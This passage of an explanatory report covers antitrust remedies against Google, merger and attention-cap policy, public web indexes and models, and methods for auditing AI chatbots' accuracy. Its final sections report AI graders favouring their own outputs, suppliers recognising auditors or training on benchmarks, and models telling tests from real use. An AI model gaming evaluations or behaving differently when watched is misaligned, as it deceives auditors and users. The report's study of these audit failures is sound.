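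A US court can forbid illegal contracts if it can reasonably infer that they helped preserve a monopoly, but it needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" before it orders a firm to sell part of its business. The quoted phrase comes from the 2001 appeal ruling in the Microsoft case. In the search case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) rejected Google's argument that this stricter standard requires proof that Google would have lost its monopoly without the contracts.

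Judge Mehta found the evidence of causation stronger than it had been against Microsoft, because Google's contracts had frozen the search market. He still found it too weak to justify a forced sale of Chrome, because Google had also kept its lead through good engineering, a trusted brand and steady investment. He set no threshold for how much of a monopoly must come from illegal conduct. This makes the test's outcome hard to predict, especially since he also wrote that lawful reasons for success don't by themselves spare a monopolist tougher remedies.

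Judge Mehta had other reasons to refuse to order a sale of Chrome. He had never found it illegal for Google to own Chrome or to make Google Search its default. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case covered only the US market. Chrome depends on Google's systems for sign-in, storage, security and updates, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could replace them without making the browser worse. The government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

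The government also wanted the power to force a sale of Android after five years if competition hadn't recovered. Mehta refused, partly because the government had offered no evidence that such a sale was feasible. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the government gave notice in February 2026 that it would appeal the remedies ruling. But the U.S. Department of Justice says in a footnote to its October brief that it is not appealing the Chrome decision. It is asking only for the payment ban.

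Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, reached a similar result in a second case. In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for software that sells advertising space on websites. Google's DFP manages a publisher's advertising space, and its AdX auctions that space to advertisers. Google had required publishers to use DFP if they wanted full access to AdX. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, release the code for DFP's auctions and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. She rejected all of this in an order on September 2, 2026, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026).

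Brinkema considered a sale "neither realistic nor needed", TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she reasoned that a break-up would be too complex, that courts don't usually order one for illegal tying, that no buyer had committed to AdX, and that AI might disrupt web advertising. Interested companies had testified, however, that they couldn't commit before examining the business. Instead, Google must let DFP work with rival exchanges as it does with AdX and give publishers more data about auctions. These duties last six years, rather than the 15 the government wanted.

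The Department of Justice (2026) described the result as substantial relief but left open an appeal against the court's refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that US agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. In the case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a judge ruled in November 2025 that the government hadn't proved that the company still had a monopoly.

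### Whether a break-up would have worked better

*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that both judges recognised the means Google used to break the law but let it keep them. It cites the Supreme Court's view that hardship to a defendant is no reason to withhold an effective remedy. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. Montoya adds that the government had evidence of Google replacing abandoned tactics with new ones. A government lawyer predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way" under conduct rules (quoted in The Current, a trade publication).

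Brinkema answered that courts don't order sales to guarantee that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again. But changing those incentives is the main advantage of a sale over a conduct order, so her answer doesn't rebut the critics' best point. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 over its advertising business. Unlike Brinkema, it said that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

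Brinkema also feared that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" would change the market before a long break-up was finished, but they could equally do so before a six-year conduct order expires. The incumbent may also gain from such changes, as Google has with Gemini.

Conduct remedies can start sooner than a sale, though, and a court can adjust them if they do harm. They also let users keep products that work well together, but they require supervision. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in the search case, needed 95 pages to settle the parties' disputes over the judgment's terms. One dispute was whether "GenAI product" should cover AI features in services such as Google Photos. Mehta limited the term to products that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics.

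A sale of Chrome might also have changed less than its supporters hoped. The new owner could have sold the default search position to the highest bidder, which would probably have been Google. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome and promised to leave its default search engine unchanged. The effect of a sale would therefore have depended on the ban on payments for default placement, which Mehta also refused. OpenAI had also expressed interest in buying Chrome, and a sale to OpenAI would have moved the browser from one large AI supplier to another.

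A web index can be copied instead of divided, so a court could in principle order Google to give a new company a full copy of its index, click records and ranking software. Both companies could then run a complete search engine. At first they would make almost all the same mistakes, but their errors would diverge as they crawled different pages and changed their rankings. This would do more for epistemic independence than making Google sell Chrome, but it would create serious privacy problems. A US court would also probably demand at least as much evidence of causation as it did when asked to order the sale of Chrome.

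### Mergers and partnerships

Stopping a merger is easier than undoing one. DFP and AdX grew out of DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google bought for $3.1 billion after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the deal in 2007. Almost two decades later, Brinkema found the business too complex to split up. Vaheesan cites a congressional count showing that Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, including Android and YouTube.

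Merger law also requires less proof. The US government can block a purchase by showing that it may substantially lessen competition, without first proving that anyone broke the law to gain a monopoly. Its usual starting point is the concentration index. If companies with market shares of $x$ and $y$ percent merge, the index rises by

$$(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2 = 2xy$$

Under the 2023 US guidelines, the government presumes that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it raises the standard concentration measure by more than 100 points. If Google, with 89% of searches, bought a search engine with 0.5% and its own web index, the measure would rise by only 89 points. The presumption wouldn't apply, although users would lose one of very few independent web indexes. An agency could still object that the purchase would entrench a dominant company. But a reviewer concerned with epistemic independence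 would start by counting the web indexes, the training datasets and the companies that control them.

AI developers have mostly raised money through partnerships, which may fall outside merger law. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It also cleared Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic without a full investigation. It did claim jurisdiction when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and licensed its technology, but it approved the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The claim of jurisdiction still makes it harder for firms to avoid review by hiring a company's staff instead of buying its shares.

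An FTC staff report from January 2025 found that cloud companies investing in AI developers had received shares of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive use of technology. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. This can make it expensive for a developer to switch clouds and may give the investor confidential information about a competitor.

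Owning a minority stake in a rival can weaken a firm's reason to compete with it. Google reportedly owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. If a user worth $10 a year in profit left Gemini for Claude and was worth as much to Anthropic, Google would lose $10 but have a claim to $1.40 of Anthropic's gain, so it would have slightly less reason to compete. Anthropic's dependence on Google's computers could affect competition more, though Anthropic also had a large agreement with Amazon.

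Banning such investments could leave fewer independent suppliers, since few other investors can pay for frontier training. In the search case, the government first asked for Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the demand because of possible unintended consequences. A better compromise would let cloud companies invest but forbid exclusivity, vetoes over a developer's products and penalties for using another cloud. It could also bar investors from having any say over training data, sources or standing instructions, which most affect a model's answers.

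### Capping one supplier's share of attention

Media law considers more than competition when mergers are reviewed. UK ministers can intervene in a media merger if it threatens the plurality of owners. In 2018 the CMA concluded on this ground that 21st Century Fox shouldn't take full control of the broadcaster Sky, because that would give the Murdoch family too much influence over news and politics.

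Some countries also set numerical limits. A US law from 2004 stops a television company from owning stations that reach more than 39% of the country's households, whether or not anyone watches them. Germany's limit is based on actual viewing. If a company's channels average 30% of viewing over a year, the law presumes that it has dominant power over public opinion. The company may not buy more channels, and regulators can require it to sell some or to give airtime to independent producers. The German rule applies even if the company grew only because viewers liked its programmes.

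A similar cap for AI would measure how much of people's attention to information goes through each supplier. It would have to add up all the services a supplier controls. A cap of 20% would limit the supplier to wiping out a 25-point electoral lead on Prat's index of media power. A supplier above the cap could follow the German model and give space to independent answers. If its share is $a$ and the cap is $c$, the fraction of its answer space it must hand over is

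$$h = 1-\frac{c}{a}$$

If the supplier had 30% of attention and the cap were 20%, it would give a third of its answer space to others. It might show another company's answer instead of its own for a random third of questions, or show both answers side by side for a larger fraction.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on what regulators count. ChatGPT gets more than half of visits to chatbot websites, so a 30% cap on chatbot use would already apply to it. The same cap on news would not affect it, because by the earlier estimate it has only about 1% of attention to news in the UK. Time spent is also a poor measure, because a short answer can replace half an hour of reading.

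A cap works badly for services that people choose freely. If a supplier grows because its answers are better, turning users away makes those users worse off. The supplier could also comply by making its product worse, or by dropping the users who earn it the least. Requiring suppliers to show independent answers avoids these problems, but people can ignore those answers, just as they rarely click on citations. In the United States, the requirement might also violate the right to free speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court has allowed stricter rules for broadcasters because they use scarce radio frequencies, which chatbots don't.

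A narrower rule would limit only the attention a supplier buys. A supplier above the threshold could no longer acquire competitors or pay to be a default, but people could still choose it. Suppose an assistant has 45% of attention, of which 20 points come from paid defaults. Ending those payments would leave it with between 25% and 45%, depending on how many people chose it anyway. If all 45 points came from free choice, the rule would not reduce its share, and independence would have to come from good alternatives and outside checks.

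### Public and non-profit web indexes

Governments and non-profit organisations can create new suppliers, which limits on large suppliers don't do. They can probably add most by building a web index, because few independent ones exist.

A group of European universities, computing centres and research institutions, including the physics laboratory CERN, produces the Open Web Index. The EU gave the project €8.5 million for three years from September 2022, and a public pilot opened in June 2025. Participating centres crawl the web, process the pages and publish the index in downloadable parts. Researchers and companies can use these parts to build their own search engines and decide how to rank results.

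The Open Web Index contains billions of pages, while Google's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to testimony in the search case. The Open Web Index also lacks Google's click records. Excluding payments to distributors, Google spent around $7 billion on search in 2021, more than 2,000 times the project's yearly grant. The project therefore cannot build a complete public rival to Google at this level of funding. A good index of official documents, scientific papers and reference works would be much cheaper and would cover many of the questions for which people most need a reliable second source.

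The search engines Ecosia and Qwant are trying to build an index that ordinary users will rely on. Ecosia is German and uses its profits for environmental projects, and Qwant is a commercial French company. Both had depended heavily on results from Microsoft's Bing. In November 2024 they announced European Search Perspective, a company they own equally, which began supplying results in France in August 2025. Microsoft showed the danger of relying on a large competitor that same month, when it closed the service that sold Bing results to many small developers.

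The two companies aimed to answer about half of their French queries and a third of their German ones from the new index by the end of 2025. Together they have millions of users, who give the index a steady supply of clicks to learn from, which the Open Web Index lacks. The index's owners can also sell its results to AI developers. They are private, so the index's survival depends on revenue and investors, but neither Google nor Microsoft can change its rankings.

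### Public and non-profit models

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most open large language models. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training text covers more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. They also excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling from the training data, even where they had older copies of those sites.

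Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million processor-hours, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 an hour. Amodei expected a leading training run to cost $5 billion or more by 2025 or 2026, more than 300 times as much. At its release, Apertus performed roughly as well as good open-weight models from 2024, so it is far behind the best systems of late 2026.

Two other programmes were under way in 2026. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, develops the Olmo models and publishes their training data. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia have promised $152 million over five years for its work. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European organisations, has €37.4 million over three years to develop open models for European languages.

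| Project | Funding | Size | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Web Index | €8.5 million from the EU | Billions of pages | Research and new search engines |
| European Search Perspective | Private | Target of half of its owners' French queries | Ecosia and Qwant |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Up to 70 billion parameters | Research, companies and public bodies |
| Olmo | $152 million promised by a US agency and Nvidia | Up to 32 billion parameters in late 2025 | Research |
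| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million, mostly public | A planned family of models | European companies and public bodies |

Commercial open-weight models already give developers many alternatives, so another model adds less than another search index. Suppose a commercial assistant gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a public one gets 20% wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Looking for disagreements between them would reveal 44% of the commercial assistant's errors, but would raise false alarms on 14% of all questions. A second commercial assistant with the same 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 with the first would reveal 40%, with false alarms on only 4%. A public model is much more useful with its own index. If using separate sources lowered the public assistant's correlation with the commercial one to 0.1, the comparison would reveal 68% of the commercial assistant's errors.

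Developers of public models also have no reason to hide how the models work. A school or health service can keep a fixed version of a public model and decide for itself when to change it, whereas the supplier of a commercial assistant usually makes that decision.

### Keeping public systems independent of governments

A government that pays for an answer system may want favourable answers. In a study of 97 countries, Simeon Djankov and colleagues (2003) found that countries with more state ownership of the media tended to have less press freedom. Many of those countries had authoritarian governments anyway, so state ownership wasn't necessarily the cause. But democracies have had similar trouble. After 2010, Hungary's ruling party gained control of the bodies that supervised public broadcasting, and coverage came to favour the government.

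Countries with more independent broadcasters separate funding and appointments from daily politics. In Germany, households pay a broadcasting fee, and an independent commission assesses how much the broadcasters need. In 2014 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and officials may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster. The BBC operates under a charter that normally lasts ten years, longer than any parliament. Funding that politicians can withdraw quickly offers less protection. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting.

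A public index or model could adopt the same safeguards, with long-term funding and a board on which no government has a majority. Its managers should publish their ranking rules, their standing instructions and every government request to remove a source. Several countries could share the work, as they do in the Open Web Index, so that no single government could shut it down.

Open publication adds a protection that broadcasters never had. If a government took over Apertus and slanted the next version, anyone could keep using the old one or train it further. An index is harder to protect this way, because a copy soon goes out of date unless someone outside the government's control keeps crawling the web. An old copy would still list SpaceX as a private company after the share sale.

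## How outsiders can check what AI systems tell people

Public indexes and open models give people more to compare an AI answer with, but most users will leave that work to outsiders such as researchers and journalists. Outsiders need different methods to check one answer, measure how often a system is wrong, and find out whether its slant or sources have changed. Someone who reads every page cited in an answer about SpaceX can judge that answer, but can't tell how often the assistant is wrong about other companies or whether it gave a different answer last week.

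### Whether citations support the answers

ALIA advises people to check that the pages a chatbot cites exist, that they support its claims, and that other reliable sources agree. The frozen Grokipedia page exists and supports the claim that SpaceX is private, so a reader would find that error only by checking another source.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) measured citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. A system needs to do well on both, because it could get perfect precision by citing one good source in a ten-sentence answer and leaving the other nine sentences uncited. Across four early AI search engines, including Neeva's, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. People also tended to find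 answers with better citations less fluent and less useful, so a supplier that trains its system on users' ratings could make the citations worse.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as missing sources and links that didn't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems affected 20%.

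Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as fact. It linked to a video from the *Telegraph* that contained none of this information.

These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary users. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which can be harder than using whichever page is best. The graders also worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they use news. But the BBC's journalists were at least willing to record progress. They found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in a similar earlier BBC test to 37%.

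The EBU was still citing the 2025 results the following July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a newer test. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, and the best three got 94–96% right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers across all six, 39% came from failing to find a relevant page and 33% from using a page on the same subject that gave different facts. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% because it had found an English-language page that gave 10–12%. A user who opened that page would conclude that it supported the answer.

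Few people open the sources that AI systems cite. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Browsing records show that people click on the sources in Google's summaries in about 1% of visits. At that rate, if 10,000 people see the same wrong summary, about 100 will open a cited page, and some of those may notice the mistake. A reader who notices a mistake on Wikipedia can correct the page for everyone, but someone who finds one in an AI answer can usually only complain to the supplier, and the next user never sees the complaint.

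### How to audit a system

To measure how often a system is wrong, an auditor chooses questions, collects and grades the answers, and publishes the results. The auditor's choices can affect the measured error rate as much as real differences between systems do.

The choice of questions affects an audit's result most. In the EBU and BBC study, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor could make any assistant look good or bad by picking questions from one end of that range. Ideally, the auditor would draw questions at random from those people ask, but only the suppliers have good records of these. The broadcasters used questions from their audiences. Suzgun and Zou based theirs on the day's news, so no system could have learned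 the answers in training.

Some test questions should contain mistakes, because users' questions do. ALIA describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used a fake video about Ukrainians dying as they fled across the river Tisza. Claude rejected the story when asked whether it was true, but when asked which river the deaths occurred in, it treated the story as fact and cited a Russian disinformation network. In the Stanford HAI audit, four leading models scored 88–96% on normal questions but only 19–70% on questions with one false detail. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time, so an audit should score the two separately.

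Auditors should collect answers as ordinary users receive them, which usually means using the app, often the free version, in the users' own country and language. An API is more convenient, but it may leave out the app's standing instructions, search tool and memory. All the questions in the Stanford audit came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the chatbots towards English-language pages. This could explain part of the accuracy gap between Hindi (79% on average) and the other five regions (89–91%). The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, as accuracy was 16–17 points lower when the chatbots had to answer without options.

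Graders should write down the correct answer and the evidence for it before they see any of the systems' answers, and they shouldn't know which system wrote which answer. On contested subjects, they need expertise. For example, the Media and Journalism Research Center used human experts to score free chatbots in 15 countries for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

Chatbots whose developers respect a publisher's restrictions on AI crawlers will score lower on a test built from that publisher's articles, so even good evidence can favour one supplier. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did, probably because the BBC restricts AI crawlers and some companies comply. Using articles from several publishers with different policies would make the test fairer.

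Finally, the auditor publishes the questions, dated answers and grades so that others can find mistakes in the audit. The results are more useful if the audit also tests what people would otherwise use, because testing chatbots alone can't show whether they do better than the alternatives. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard of how AI chatbots and search engines handle false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

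### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a system's true error rate is $p$, and an auditor wants to be 95% confident that the measured rate is within $E$ of it. If the answers are a random sample, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

If the error rate is near 10%, auditors need to grade 865 answers to estimate it within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. If a trained person needs ten minutes to grade an answer and earns $50 an hour, grading 865 answers costs about $7,200, so a newspaper or a charity could afford a basic audit.

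Rare but serious errors need a different calculation. A system with error rate $p$ gets through $n$ questions without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers to 300 medical questions could still give them about 1% of the time. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million medical questions a month would give a million dangerous answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the NPR and NewsGuard test had 30 questions. A chatbot that answered all 30 correctly could still fail on almost 10% of similar questions.

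Repeated answers to the same question add less information than the same number of independent answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports an audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. That makes 1,540 answers per chatbot, but a chatbot that gets a question wrong on Monday will often get it wrong on Tuesday too. The formula for the effective number of AI systems also applies to repeated answers. If the errors in a chatbot's answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, its 70 answers to that question carry about as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and all 1,540 carry about as much as 27. They would give a poor estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong in general, but a good record of whether its answers to those 22 questions change.

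### Detecting a change in slant or sources

Full Fact found that none of the chatbots it tested repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and a few answered inconsistently over time. An audit done on a single day could have found the outdated information, but not the answers that changed over time.

Asking the same questions each time makes a change much easier to detect. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 10% to 12%. An auditor who asks new questions each time needs about 3,800 answers before the change and 3,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the auditor repeats the same questions, and 3% of the answers go from right to wrong while 1% go the other way, about 780 questions are enough. The auditor should still replace some questions regularly, because suppliers may learn the old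 ones and because the world changes.

Outsiders can more easily notice a drop in citations to a large source than to a small one. When Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52%, outsiders could have detected the change by comparing about 300 citations from before the fall with 300 from after it. If a local newspaper's share fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, they would need more than 10,000 citations from each period, although the newspaper would have lost a larger proportion of its share. Auditors who care about small sources should therefore ask questions whose answers ought to cite those sources, such as questions about the newspaper's town.

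A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the AI system never changes, so an auditor needs a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm each result. Weekly tests would raise fewer false alarms, but they could easily have missed Grok's claims about South Africa in May 2025.

Each record needs the date, the exact question, the app version, the country, the full answer and copies of the cited pages. Without the copies, an auditor can't tell whether the assistant changed or the page did. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines which sources ten AI systems show people who ask about news and politics in Hungary. If researchers repeat the exercise with the same questions, they can compare their results with those from 2026 to detect changes.

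Sampling can show when an answer changed, but usually not why, as when Reddit disappeared from ChatGPT's citations. It would have helped if OpenAI had published a dated notice saying whether it had changed the model, the standing instructions, the retrieval system or a licence, and which kinds of answers it expected the change to affect.

Suppliers can fairly object to detailed notices because they make many small changes, and because a precise description of a new ranking rule would help brands manipulate it. Klonick and DiResta point out that brands already work to get their content into AI answers. A reasonable compromise would be a short public notice for large changes, such as one that halves a major source's share of citations, and a full log that regulators and approved researchers can inspect.

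### When every user gets a different answer

An auditor with a new account sees the answers a new user would get. Many users have months of stored memories, and ALIA warns that memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one conversation into later ones. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to adapt to their users far more than today's do.

Personalisation quickly makes audits expensive. An auditor who wants separate error rates for five countries, three political outlooks, and accounts with and without memory has 30 groups to test. At 865 answers per group, grading all 25,950 answers would cost about $216,000. Testing whether one trait matters is cheaper, for example with scripted conservative and liberal users. About 385 answers to each type of user give an 80% chance of detecting a slant that appears in 50% of answers to one type and 60% of answers to the other.

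Artificial accounts may still behave unlike real people. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to share their conversations or install a browser extension, as Agarwal and Sen did to study Google's summaries. Volunteers may not be typical users either, and their conversations can reveal illnesses or family problems. The supplier has the most complete record of real conversations. A good audit of personalised answers would probably use a random sample of that record, with identifying details removed, inside a secure system that the supplier can't alter.

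### What the law lets researchers see

The lack of outside evidence has already affected a court decision. In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. Radsch (2026) recounts in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the judge had heard no testimony from a publisher and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Agarwal and Sen's experiment came too late to inform his decision.

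The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law from the Digital Markets Act, gives researchers a way to get some evidence from suppliers. Its strictest rules apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group, which already included Google Search, on August 31, 2026. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets a January 2027 deadline for OpenAI to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights.

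This decision classifies ChatGPT as a search engine, but it is unclear how far the rules reach beyond its search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says the designation covers information retrieval but not the chat function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests the chat function may fall within OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". It also argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects media pluralism. For the SpaceX question, the DSA's duties apply if ChatGPT searches the web and repeats an outdated page. They may not apply if it gives the same wrong answer from its training, and a researcher may be unable to tell which happened.

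Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), those who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit organisations, can get data publicly accessible on a service's interface. This access suits a public platform better than a chatbot, whose answers mostly appear in private conversations. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. The supplier can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

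AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, made one of the first Article 40(4) requests in the week the new access rules took effect in October 2025. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Once OpenAI's duties apply, researchers could ask for ChatGPT's daily citation shares by website and the dates of changes to its retrieval system. They might then be able to tell why Reddit disappeared from ChatGPT's citations.

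The DSA also requires an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the supplier has met its legal duties, which doesn't necessarily involve measuring how often its answers are wrong. A supplier could pass by assessing the risk of false medical answers and taking reasonable steps to reduce it, even if nobody outside the company knew the error rate.

The EU's AI Act applies to the underlying models, so it reaches companies whose chatbots the DSA doesn't cover. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that many developers follow focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so dropping a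 newspaper or giving an outdated company profile would rarely count as a systemic risk. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, but unlike the DSA, it gives outside researchers no general right of access.

Another AI Act rule concerns the pages that AI systems may cite. Since August 2, 2026, publishers of text meant to inform the public have had to disclose in some cases that AI wrote it, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a page without a label may still be AI-written.

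### Terms of service that prohibit testing

Researchers can also test a system without asking for internal data, but the supplier's terms may forbid the methods they need. OpenAI's terms of use have prohibited automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. Collecting 25,950 answers by hand would take more than 430 hours, even at one minute each. Auditors who create fake accounts may also break rules against false identities.

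In the United States, the main legal risk of breaking a company's terms of service is a lawsuit for breach of contract. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that academics who wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination would not violate the main US computer crime law just by breaking the websites' terms. Companies can also disable researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Losing an account can do more harm to a study that tracks changes over time than to a one-off audit, because the researchers can't go back and collect the data they missed.

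*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing AI systems in good faith. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. A developer can make a voluntary promise quickly, but it may then decide who counts as acting in good faith. A law could give that decision to a regulator or court.

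EU law offers researchers some protection. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because X obstructed researchers' access to public data and its terms prohibited them from collecting the data themselves. This precedent should help people who study large platforms and search engines. It is less clear whether it protects someone who sends thousands of automated questions to a chatbot, since the answers don't exist until the researcher asks.

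### Where audits fail

Using AI systems as graders greatly reduces the cost of an audit, but a grader may share the errors of the system it is checking. Suppose two assistants and a grader each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the grader marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees. If the grader's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the assistant from its own family and 0.4 with those of the other, it will report error rates of 3.6% and 10.8%, a threefold difference between two equally accurate assistants.

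AI graders may also prefer their own style. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise summaries they had written, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. Giving the grader a verified answer makes it rely less on what it learned in training, though the grader can still misread an answer. Choosing AI reviewers from different model families, as Törnberg advises, also helps. In the Stanford HAI audit's test without answer options, three AI judges produced stable rankings of the chatbots, which is some reassurance. But the judges could share a bias, so people should also grade a random sample of the answers.

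Human auditors can have a financial reason to be lenient. Full Fact agrees with the head of Microsoft AI that people embedded in AI companies shouldn't audit them. An outside firm may face similar pressure if the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally hired their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% were breaking it. In a randomised experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several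 things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

Under the DSA, the supplier chooses and pays its own auditor. The law forbids fees that depend on the result, requires a gap between auditing and related consulting work, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same supplier. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to keep its client still has a reason not to upset it. A regulator could instead collect a fee from each supplier and assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. Some obligations have no outside check. Companies that receive Google's search data in the EU must pass external audits, but Google's own figures on costs and filtering are not externally audited, which DuckDuckGo has complained about (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

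Even an honest auditor can get misleading results if the supplier recognises the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI supplier could recognise an auditor's account, internet address or published questions, and answer those requests with a better model or more search time. Training on a public benchmark, a less deliberate form of cheating, could also improve its answers to the test questions.

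Sometimes a company submits a different product for testing than the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, but released a different version to the public. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

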